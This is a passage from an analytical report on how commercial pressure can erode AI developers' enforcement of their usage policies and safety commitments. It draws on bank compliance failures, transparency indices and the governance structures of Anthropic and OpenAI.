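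Each company had a product ready to launch and settled on the reading that let it go ahead, as one would expect if commercial pressure was at work. But three cases cannot show how often companies give in to that pressure, because a watchdog looks for launches that broke a promise and would not notice one that a company quietly delayed. Companies have also shown restraint. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's skill at breaking into computer systems, although many customers would have paid for it.

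### Rivals or revenue?

Pressure from rivals and pressure for revenue can both make a company want to release models sooner, but either can exist without the other. A charity that sold nothing might still refuse to pause for fear that a careless competitor would get ahead, and even a monopolist might let its chatbot flatter people so that they use it more. Meta's chatbot standards and xAI's paywall look more like responses to revenue pressure, while the reasons Anthropic gave for weakening its pledge are close to the charity's fear of a careless competitor.

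A developer needs income to keep competing. Hermle and Leicht argued that the investors and computing companies who pay for training will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company founded to promote safety must act much like one that maximizes profit. On this view, Anthropic's managers could care only about keeping up with less careful rivals and still make the same decisions as managers who cared only about money.

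The scope of a weakened promise can help distinguish the two motives. A developer worried only about falling behind in research could keep an unconditional promise not to sell a dangerous model while continuing to study it in private. Anthropic's clause applies the same exception to both development and release. Anthropic could reply that it could not pay for the research without sales. That may well be true, but it would concede that revenue is part of the reason for the exception.

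Fear of being overtaken and the desire for revenue need different remedies. A law that required every developer to meet the same conditions before a launch would remove most of that fear, but it would do much less to stop developers from loosening their rules for revenue. American banks all had to monitor payments under the same laws, and TD Bank still saved money by monitoring fewer of them.

### Two restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed

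In the same month that it weakened its pledge to pause, Anthropic gave up a customer rather than change its rules. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to lift its two restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), on a website that tracks companies' terms, rates the change as harmful to government agencies and defense contractors that used Anthropic's models.

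The contract was worth at most $200 million, but the designation put far more revenue at risk because contractors with military business might also drop Claude. Anthropic's chief financial officer told a court in March that the government's actions could cut the year's revenue by up to several billion dollars. He had reason to give a high estimate, since the company was asking the court to intervene. Anthropic went on to earn $33 billion in nine months, but the managers who refused could not have known how well the year would go, or counted on the publicity that took Claude to the top of Apple's download charts within days.

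This is the best evidence that a major developer will sometimes keep a rule at great commercial cost. It is hard to explain if revenue decides everything at Anthropic. However, Anthropic refused only two uses and remained willing to do other military work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike that killed around 120 children in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

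Anthropic's published policy bans the use of Claude for targeting and battlefield management, but Anthropic can tailor its rules for government customers. Outsiders would therefore have to read the contracts to know which restrictions a military customer accepted.

Hours after the refusal, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. The Pentagon had quickly found another supplier, which partly bore out Kaplan's worry about acting alone. But OpenAI said that it had also ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, as well as for high-stakes automated decisions, and that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. Critics said the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits it had punished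 Anthropic for demanding, and the dispute may have been as much about who would enforce the limits as about the limits themselves.

Courts have so far reached different conclusions about the government's two designations, which it issued under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

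If the majority's reasoning stands, every developer that sells to the American government will have more to lose by restricting how its models are used. A company can enforce a usage policy only if it keeps some control over its models after the sale, and the court accepted that this control was the risk.

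## What early signs would reveal drift at an AI developer?

Anyone who kept a copy of an old rule can see how it has changed, but weaker enforcement of an unchanged rule is much harder to notice from outside. Most of the drift at Meta and the banks was weaker enforcement. Their internal records, together with Volkswagen's, suggest eight measurements that could reveal drift at an AI developer before a leak or a prosecution does.

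| Sign | Where it appeared | What to measure at an AI developer | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating share of revenue | Meta projected 10.1% for 2024 | Revenue from prohibited uses as a share of the total, and its trend | Finance staff, board, auditor |
| Time to action | TD Bank took nearly four months to close an account | Days from the first flag to a confirmed violation, and from there to a restriction | Enforcement staff, auditor |
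| Tolerance by size of account | Meta let some big spenders collect over 500 strikes | Confirmed violations before a ban, for small and large customers | Enforcement staff, auditor |
| Share of use monitored | TD Bank left 92% of its transactions unscreened | Share of requests that software screens for the main prohibited uses | Engineers, auditor |
| Safeguards spending | TD Bank kept its budget flat while it grew | Enforcement spending per million requests | Finance staff, board |
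| Approval from sales | Business executives at HSBC Mexico overruled the committee on suspicious accounts | Share of proposed bans that sales staff delayed or stopped | Enforcement staff, board |
| Exemptions | Meta left partners' flagged ads running until someone reviewed them | Share of revenue from exempt customers, and how often they break the rules | Sales and enforcement staff, auditor |
| Better results in tests than in use | Volkswagen's cars were cleaner in the laboratory than on the road | Gap between the results testers get and those from random samples | Auditor, partly the public |

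The public could see the other seven only if the company published them.

### Measuring the signs

Most of these quantities have an easy version that is misleading. For example, averaging the time to action over closed cases leaves out the ones still waiting. Suppose a developer receives ten flags, closes four accounts within two days and leaves the other six untouched for three months. The average for closed cases is at most two days. The share of flags resolved within a week, 40%, is less misleading because it counts all ten flags.

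Measuring a developer's tolerance for large accounts requires both the number of violations and the rate per request. Suppose a developer bans a small customer after four violations in 10,000 requests but keeps a large one after 400 in ten million. The large customer breaks the rules a tenth as often per request, but its 400 violations can harm 400 people. Serious violations need a separate count, because one attempt to build a weapon may justify a ban whatever the customer's size.

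The share of use that a developer monitors should be calculated out of all use its policy covers. Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers, so their requests belong in the total even if another company keeps the records. An auditor should also check that the monitoring works. TD Bank added Zelle payments to monitoring scenarios that those payments could hardly ever trigger, and a developer could similarly screen every request with software that hardly ever flags a violation. The auditor could plant requests that break the rules and count how many raise an alert.

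Safety spending is best measured per request rather than as a share of revenue, because a developer that halves its prices may handle twice as many requests for the same income. A fall in spending per request can be harmless if better software does the same work for less, but it is more worrying if the backlog of unreviewed flags is growing at the same time.

A log of bans that sales staff stopped would not include bans that nobody proposed. Meta's enforcement team suggested closing only the worst of the Chinese accounts it had examined, perhaps because it expected resistance to anything more. A low number of vetoes could mean that the enforcement team is independent or that it has given up. An auditor could tell the difference by comparing proposed bans with confirmed violators.

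Exemptions can be reasonable, since a security researcher may need help with attack code that the developer would refuse to write for anyone else. ConductAtlas calls Anthropic's option of separate terms for government customers "a two-tier enforcement regime". Exemptions suggest drift if exempt customers break the rules that still apply to them more often than other customers do.

An auditor could compare tests with ordinary use by sending the same prohibited requests from accounts the developer knows belong to testers and from anonymous accounts. If the developer blocks 98% of requests from the first group and 80% from the second, its safeguards depend on who is asking. The auditor would also need a random sample of real use, because real violators disguise their requests better than most testers do.

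### A developer that outgrows its reviewers

An imaginary developer triples its revenue in a year but increases its number of reviewers by only a fifth. Its software screens every request and flags all the violators, along with some honest customers. Reviewers find that 40% of flagged accounts are breaking the rules, and they ban those. Each reviewer costs $150,000 a year and can check 5,000 accounts in that time. A violator pays $500 on average before being banned, or $1,000 by the end of the year if nobody reviews the account.

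| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Requests | 100 billion | 300 billion |
| Reviewers | 100 | 120 |
| Accounts flagged | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Accounts reviewed | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| **Accounts banned** | **200,000** | **240,000** |
| Violators still active | 0 | 360,000 |
| Share of requests screened | 100% | 100% |
| Share of flags reviewed | 100% | 40% |
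| Review spending per million requests | $150 | $60 |
| Revenue from banned customers, as a share of the total | 5% | 2% |
| Revenue from all violators, as a share of the total | 5% | 8% |

The number of violators tripled from the first year to the second, but the developer had only 20% more reviewers, so it banned only 20% more accounts. The share of violators it banned fell from all of them to two in five, yet it can truthfully announce that bans rose by 20%.

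The software still screens every request, and two other figures would also reassure outsiders. If the developer reported only revenue from customers it had identified as violators, as Anthropic did in its estimate of 5% to 7%, the share would fall from 5% to 2%. The share from all violators rose to 8%, because the 240,000 banned customers paid $120 million and the 360,000 violators nobody had reviewed paid $360 million. The average time to close a case would stay the same if reviewers checked the newest flags first.

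To keep up, the developer would have needed 300 reviewers. The extra 180 would have cost $27 million, less than half a percent of revenue. Banning violators promptly would also have reduced their payments from $480 million to $300 million. So the developer gained about $207 million by falling behind, nearly seven eighths of it from violators' payments rather than saved wages. Its managers might have thought only about the wages, as TD Bank's seem to have done.

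Totals like these do not show who is waiting for review. Suppose 200 of the remaining violators are businesses that paid $450,000 each, or $90 million in total, a quarter of what the unreviewed violators paid. At the usual pace, one reviewer could have checked all 200 in about two weeks. The numbers in the table would be the same whether the 200 stayed because the sales department had asked for more time or because, by chance, they had not yet been reviewed. Evidence of a request from sales would be in the records on large accounts and sales approvals.

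### What developers publish now

Anthropic's real ban counts are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 and 690,000 for the next six months, a fall of more than a third. The count then rose to 11.4 million by early 2026. Anthropic does not publish the number of flags, requests or reviewers alongside these totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fall meant laxer enforcement or the rise meant stricter enforcement.

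The ban counts also combine very different offenses. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy or because someone opened it in a country the company does not serve. In August 2025, its report described bans as a response to usage policy violations. The 2026 report adds breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. If Anthropic also began counting bans for those breaches, the earlier and later totals are not comparable.

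Appeals against bans are somewhat more informative. Anthropic granted about 4% of them in the second half of 2024, 3% a year later (1,700 of 52,000), and nearly 11% in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A company that raised its enforcement threshold to keep paying customers would normally ban fewer honest people by mistake, so a smaller share of appeals would succeed. The rise is therefore slight evidence against drift in 2026, although Anthropic may only have judged appeals more generously.

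EU law requires some reporting. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its automated detection, users' reports and action against accounts, but the law covers only certain features of the Claude app, not what business customers build on the models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen developers on what they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two of these cover how a company enforces its usage policy and whether it publishes enforcement statistics. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then dispute the results. Anthropic was the only company to earn every point on usage policies. OpenAI earned 60% and Meta 40%.

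Companies earn these points for disclosing information, whatever it shows, so one that published a very long time to action could score as well as one that published a short one. Wan and colleagues also give credit to a developer that lacks certain information if it admits this and names the company that has it. That is fair in a measure of transparency, but a developer could score well while seeing very little of what its customers do. All thirteen companies disclosed which uses they prohibit, but none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model, so outsiders cannot calculate a ban rate from the number of bans.

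The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which the researchers interpret as a decline in transparency. Some of the fall probably reflects harder questions, since they kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. A developer's own indicators would have the same problem if it redefined them every year.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. The scores depend on what companies had made public, so a company with good security could score zero if it had not disclosed it. Wan and colleagues later found that eight of their thirteen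 companies described such protections, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. It is harder to know whether outside measurement also changes companies' practices.

The Future of Life Institute calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Yet none of the 37 indicators in its 2026 index measures how well a developer enforces its usage policy. The index is based on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, so it depends heavily on what companies chose to reveal.

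### Changes missing from a company's own summary

Comparing old and new rules takes time, and most people rely on the company's summary of what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested how complete these summaries are for frontier safety frameworks. Zhu collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks, split the older versions into individual commitments and looked for each one in the next version. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, a threshold or the person responsible. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's summary would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

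Companies had published summaries for eight of the revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The summaries omitted 118 of the changes (30%) and described another 134 too vaguely for a reader to learn what had happened, so they failed to identify 64% in total. They failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

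Google DeepMind once used a doubling of the pace of progress as part of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic's February 2026 revision made 86 material changes, and Zhu found that its summary did not clearly identify 58 of them. Anthropic explained at length why it had weakened its pledge to pause, but did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. xAI published no summary for any of the four revisions Zhu examined.

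Among existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share that weakened a framework to just under half.

The study does not establish why companies leave things out, and it has no data on revenue. Zhu considers two theories from the sociology of organizations. Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster helps explain why people who write summaries overlook details, but not why they overlook more of the unfavorable ones. Meyer and Rowan's argument that organizations keep up appearances for outsiders fits that pattern better. Employees may also simply be more eager to write about a new safeguard when they are proud of it.

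Zhu used Claude models to classify the commitments and to check the results, and no other person classified them independently. The checks agreed well on whether a summary mentioned a change at all, but less well on whether a vague mention was enough, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied, but Zhu published the data and quotations so that others can check them.

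The same method would work for usage policies. The end of OpenAI's ban on military uses would count as a silent change, because the company did not mention it in its changelog.

### Better detection, gaming and privacy

Reported violations can rise while actual violations fall, if a developer gets better at detecting them. Suppose violators supply 6% of a developer's revenue and it detects half of them, so it reports 3%. The next year the true share falls to 5%, but the developer detects 90% of violators and reports 4.5%, which is half as much again as the year before. If it kept the older records, the developer could avoid this confusion by also applying the new detection method to a sample from the previous year. It would find 5.4% for that year, so a comparison using the same method would show a fall from 5.4% to 4.5%.

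Companies can also game any indicator that others use to judge them. A developer that had to publish its time to action could make its software wait for stronger evidence before flagging an account, so that the measurement started later. It could raise its ban count by closing thousands of free accounts that one spammer had opened. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts such gaming. Publishing two indicators together makes gaming harder. For instance, waiting longer to flag accounts shortens the reported time to action but should raise the share of violators in a random sample.

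If a developer has agreed not to keep some businesses' prompts, it cannot determine exactly how much of its revenue comes from customers who break its rules. Suppose these private customers supply 30% of revenue, and a random sample of the rest shows that violators supply 6% of that remaining revenue, or 4.2% of the total. The true share could be anywhere from 4.2%, if none of the private customers break the rules, to 34.2%, if all of them do. The most likely figure may be close to 6%, but customers who break the rules have a reason to ask for privacy. An honest report would include the share of revenue that the developer could not sample.

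Software can reduce this gap by sorting requests into categories as they arrive and keeping only the totals. Anthropic has published anonymized findings from a million consumer conversations, and Wan and colleagues say this puts it ahead of other companies in transparency about use. An auditor given only such totals would still have to trust the software that did the sorting, because the original requests would be gone.

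Outsiders will miss much of this even if developers publish more. Meta's 95% threshold became known through leaked papers and TD Bank's flat compliance budget through a guilty plea, not through public reports. Researchers could catch Volkswagen's cars polluting without the company's records because they could drive the cars themselves. Anyone can buy access to an AI model and try to misuse it, but the developer may treat the test as a violation and ban the tester. That is why one of Wan and colleagues' indicators is whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith.

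## What can a company build into itself to keep enforcement independent of sales?

A growing backlog of flagged accounts is a useful warning only if someone who sees it can act without permission from the people who would lose the sale. Banks have spent decades designing jobs, budgets and pay rules to make that possible, but several of the banks that failed had many of these safeguards on paper. AI developers have added boards and trusts meant to restrain the whole company, which are less common.

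### Three lines of control

The usual design is the "three lines of defense," which the Institute of Internal Auditors promoted in 2013 and revised in 2020 as the Three Lines Model. Business units check the customers they bring in. Compliance and risk staff write the detailed rules, and monitor and challenge the business units. Internal auditors test whether both groups are doing their jobs, and they report to the board rather than to management.

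In a marketplace, the salesperson who signs up a handbag dealer would ask for the manufacturer's invoices. A compliance team would read buyers' complaints and close accounts. An auditor would pick a hundred accounts at random each quarter and check whether the compliance team had applied the rules to them correctly.

The design depends on people being able to disagree with their colleagues without being penalized. If the sales director decides the compliance manager's bonus, the compliance team isn't independent of sales in practice. Auditors can report a problem, but they can't order anyone to fix it.

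### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had compliance staff, internal auditors and a code of ethics that prohibited fake sales. Yet it dismissed about 5,300 employees between 2011 and 2016 for improper sales practices, such as opening accounts customers had not asked for. The bank later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorized. It agreed in September 2016 to pay $185 million in penalties, and its independent directors published a report on the causes in April 2017.

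The directors mainly blamed the sales targets in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. Managers called these targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Branch employees' pay and prospects depended heavily on how many products they sold. An employee who could not persuade a customer to take a second account could open it anyway. The bank fired people it caught doing this but kept the targets that encouraged it. An internal investigation had warned in 2004 that employees felt they could not reach their goals without cheating.

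The people at Wells Fargo who might have challenged the sales targets were in a weak position. The bank gave its divisions great independence, and the Community Bank's risk officer reported mainly to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division. The bank's chief risk officer had little authority over her staff. Internal auditors generally found the sales controls well designed, and did not think it was their job to ask why so many employees broke the rules. In May 2015 managers told a board committee that 230 employees had been dismissed. The directors wrote that they learned the total, 5,300, only from the settlement more than a year later.

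That last finding deserves some caution, since the directors were explaining a failure that happened while they or their colleagues supervised the bank. The criticism of the reporting lines is easier to trust because anyone with an organization chart could check it.

Unlike at Meta, the violations at Wells Fargo earned very little. The bank at first refunded only about $2.6 million in fees on the suspect accounts, so measuring revenue from violations would have missed almost all of the problem. An AI developer that paid its sales staff for each new business account could have the same problem, even if the false accounts never bought anything.

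After the settlement, the bank dropped product sales goals in its branches and moved risk staff out of the divisions. It also withheld or took back more than $180 million in executives' pay.

### Who the compliance head works for

One remedy for what went wrong at Wells Fargo is to have the head of compliance report to the board, and to give the board alone the power to appoint or dismiss that person and set their pay. The sales director can then argue against a ban but cannot punish whoever imposes it. Compliance staff also need to be independent of the divisions, because otherwise their head will hear only what the divisions want to pass on. Board members also need figures that managers have not selected for them.

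An independent head can do little without staff, as TD Bank's flat budget showed. A company can instead use a formula that raises the enforcement budget as the work grows, and the formula should account for risk as well as volume. Suppose a developer receives a million flags a year, of which 10,000 are serious and take two hours each to review, while the rest take five minutes each. It needs 102,500 hours of review. If the number of serious flags rises to 30,000 and the total stays at a million, it needs about 141,000 hours. A budget based only on the number of flags would still cover 102,500 hours, more than a quarter too few.

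A budget based on flags is also flawed, because managers could cut it by making the software raise fewer of them. TD Bank changed its scenarios for much the same reason. Basing the budget on the number of customers and requests instead, with more money for riskier types of business, makes this harder.

Some evidence suggests that strong risk departments help. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score included how the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's and how experienced the board's risk committee was. Groups with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. But these results concern bad loans and losses rather than misconduct. They are also better evidence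 that independence and prudence go together than that one causes the other, since cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and lend carefully.

### Pay, and taking it back

Suppose a salesperson earns a 5% commission on a $2 million contract, and six months later the developer finds that the customer is running a fraud operation. If she can keep the $100,000 anyway, she has no financial reason to ask questions before signing. Having to return it would give her a good reason to ask, but also a reason to keep quiet about any later doubts. The company therefore also needs reviewers whose pay does not depend on sales. Holmström and Milgrom's economic model suggests paying them a flat salary, since a bonus per ban would encourage careless bans.

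Problems caused by executives' decisions can take much longer to appear. British rules introduced in 2015 required banks to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years. Even seven years would not have been long enough to reclaim the first bonuses paid under TD Bank's flat budget, which began ten years before the bank's guilty plea.

Since late 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses when a correction to the accounts shows that the bonuses were too high. This rule does little to help enforce a usage policy, because a spammer's payments are real revenue and discovering the spam would not normally change the accounts. A developer that wanted to recover bonuses for lax enforcement would have to write its own rule.

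Research on bonus recovery is mostly about accounting, and the results are mixed. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2012 that companies corrected their accounts less often after voluntarily adopting bonus recovery provisions. In 2015 they found that these companies manipulated their bookkeeping less but relied more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to improve their profits. Total manipulation did not fall. An executive who risked losing a bonus over late bans might similarly arrange for the company to detect fewer violations.

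### What to do with violators' money

A company can reduce the temptation to tolerate violations by changing how it treats the resulting revenue internally. The mildest step is not to count that revenue toward sales targets. A team that sold $100 million, including $6 million to customers the company later banned, would get credit for $94 million.

The company could also exclude a customer's payments from everyone's targets and bonuses until it finishes investigating that customer. For the hypothetical customer who paid a developer $10,000 a day, this would exclude the $310,000 paid between the first flag and the end of access a month later, so no manager would gain by delaying the review. The published accounts would still have to include that money as revenue.

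A company can go further by donating what it earns from customers who violate its rules. If serving a violator costs $60 for every $100 in sales, donating the $40 profit means the company neither gains nor loses by keeping the customer. Donating the full $100 means it loses $60, which gives it a reason to act early.

A company that donates all its revenue from violators can still benefit from it, because investors also value growth. Before Anthropic's listing, a Reuters article that KSL published as *Who controls powerful AI?* reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. That was about 22 times the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. If investors valued all revenue at that multiple, $100 million a year from violators could add $2.2 billion to the company's market value, even if it donated every dollar.

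A company that gives up only the violating revenue it finds also has a reason to find less. It could avoid this by estimating its total violating revenue from a random sample of accounts and giving up that amount, regardless of how much its ordinary enforcement caught. An outside party would need to draw the sample.

According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a fund for public benefit, subject to shareholders' approval, and its board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value. The fund could do a lot of good, but it is not tied to revenue from customers who break the company's rules. Because it grows with the company, it does not make a prohibited customer any less attractive.

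### Written reasons for exemptions

Some customers deserve exceptions, so a company needs a way to grant them without letting the sales department decide. It can require a written record of each exception that names the approver and states the reason, the revenue involved and an expiry date. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a similar rule for releasing a model over a safety objection. The company would have to name the decision-maker and record the reasons before the release, so the chief executive could not "proceed first and explain later".

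Requiring written reasons for an exemption is weak protection on its own. At HSBC Mexico, "a nice letter" from the business side was enough to keep a suspicious customer. Someone with no interest in the sale has to read the reasons and be able to refuse. Lawyers may also discourage candid records, because a note saying that a ban would cost too much is damaging in court, as Meta has found. An expiry date is harder to evade, because the exemption ends unless somebody argues for it again.

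### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty lets them turn down revenue but seldom forces them to. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly".

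Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over this balance, so scam victims cannot. Shareholders need 2% of the shares to sue a private company, but shares worth $2 million are enough if the company is listed. Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026, therefore gave many more investors the right to sue. They seem more likely to complain of too little profit than too much.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Its trustees hold no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026), and they elect four of the seven directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the Trust can block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot order the company to close a profitable account. They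 can advise, and they can replace directors who tolerate violations, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a spammer.

The trustees have a direct say in one kind of safety decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the Trust must both approve it, as Sharma explains. This check is valuable because Anthropic used a similar argument about competitors when it weakened its pledge to pause. However, it does not cover enforcement of the usage policy.

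The Trust's record so far gives reason for concern. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post (loops, 2026), a director the Trust had elected resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not filled the seat by early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. For about five months, the Trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to elect.

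The other concern is that trustees may go on to work for the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he had been lenient with the company. But a trustee who hopes to work there has a reason not to annoy its managers, and requiring trustees to wait two years before joining would remove most of that incentive.

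### What the listing changed

The public can buy only one class of Anthropic's shares, and that class can carry at most 49.9% of the vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with the other 50.1%. That share also lets them elect the three directors the Trust does not choose. It disappears if the number of founders in the company stays below three for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

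Investors therefore can't vote the directors out for giving up sales. This protects a board that wants to enforce its rules, but it doesn't make a board want to enforce them. Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at Meta, and Meta still had revenue guardrails. Anthropic's founders have a financial interest in growth too. Each owns about 240 million shares, which would be worth roughly $21 billion at the expected valuation. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave each with more than $4 billion.

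The Trust's position is less secure than its majority suggests. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he considers it a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. To enforce the trust agreement in court, outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year beforehand and throughout the case. Few investors could afford a stake that large at the expected valuation.

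Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its rules, including the one requiring independent nominating committees. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, KSL reports. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, so this committee would be a natural place for the Safeguards Team to take a dispute with sales.

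For everyday enforcement, the enforcement team's position within the company matters more than the company's share classes. Outsiders would learn a great deal from knowing whether the team's head can close a large account over a sales executive's objection, and who sets the team's budget. Anthropic and OpenAI could each disclose both without helping anyone evade detection.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

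A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business and can appoint or remove all of its directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI accepted these terms in an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. On paper, the committee has clearer power than Anthropic's Trust over a launch, and so over the income from it. Like the Trust, it is designed for decisions about models rather than customers.

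The Foundation also owns 26% of the business. It needs that wealth for its charitable work, but the stake gives it a reason to want more revenue, and Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and another Foundation director, Paul Christiano, attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

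Aprill also said it is hard to know how well the company is governed, because it has to disclose so little. The best-known use of such power at OpenAI predates the agreement. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. The episode is still relevant because the board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make its decision last.

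The prospect of a public listing could weaken the present terms before the listing itself tests them. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change the agreement.

### Can a company restrain its own income?

All these bodies depend on the income they are supposed to limit. Revenue pays the reviewers, and employees who own shares gain when it grows. Anthropic's creditors and partners add to the pressure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets. A compliance head who reports to the board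 may still be reporting to people who worry about the same targets.

A company depends on its total income, and violators usually supply a small part of it. Anthropic earned at most $2.3 billion from violators in nine months and has about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. It could ban them all without endangering anybody's salary. Judges are also paid by governments they sometimes rule against, which they can do because the government can't easily dismiss them or cut their pay. A company can give its enforcement staff a modest version of the same protection.

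This reply is weaker when the safety decision concerns the main product. Delaying a new flagship model could cost far more than banning spammers, and might lose customers permanently. Sharma suggests that before boards approve a launch, they ask their finance chief to work out how a 90-day delay would affect the company, including its cash, customer contracts and executive pay. If the company could not survive the delay, its promise to pause was never very credible, and the directors would learn this before they had to decide.

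Internal staff also have the advantage of seeing problems before any outsider can. Wells Fargo's staff described the trouble with sales targets in 2004, but the bank didn't drop the targets until 2016, after it had agreed to pay penalties.

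## What outside pressure has made companies enforce their rules?

Taiwan made Meta verify its advertisers by threatening fines larger than the company's profits on the island. Meta had avoided this step in most of the world. Few outside measures have such direct evidence that they worked. Companies often reform under pressure from several authorities at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the change, and many reforms exist mainly on paper.

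### A fine larger than the profit

In 2023 Taiwan passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Regulators also wanted Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for and got more time, but still did too little to satisfy the regulators, according to internal documents that Reuters (2025) described. In 2024 the regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

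The calculation is easy to believe. Staff estimated that 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth about $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. Fines for 1,900 ads would have equaled that sum, and the Alzheimer's ad in Rhode Island's complaint by itself ran in more than 2,000 versions.

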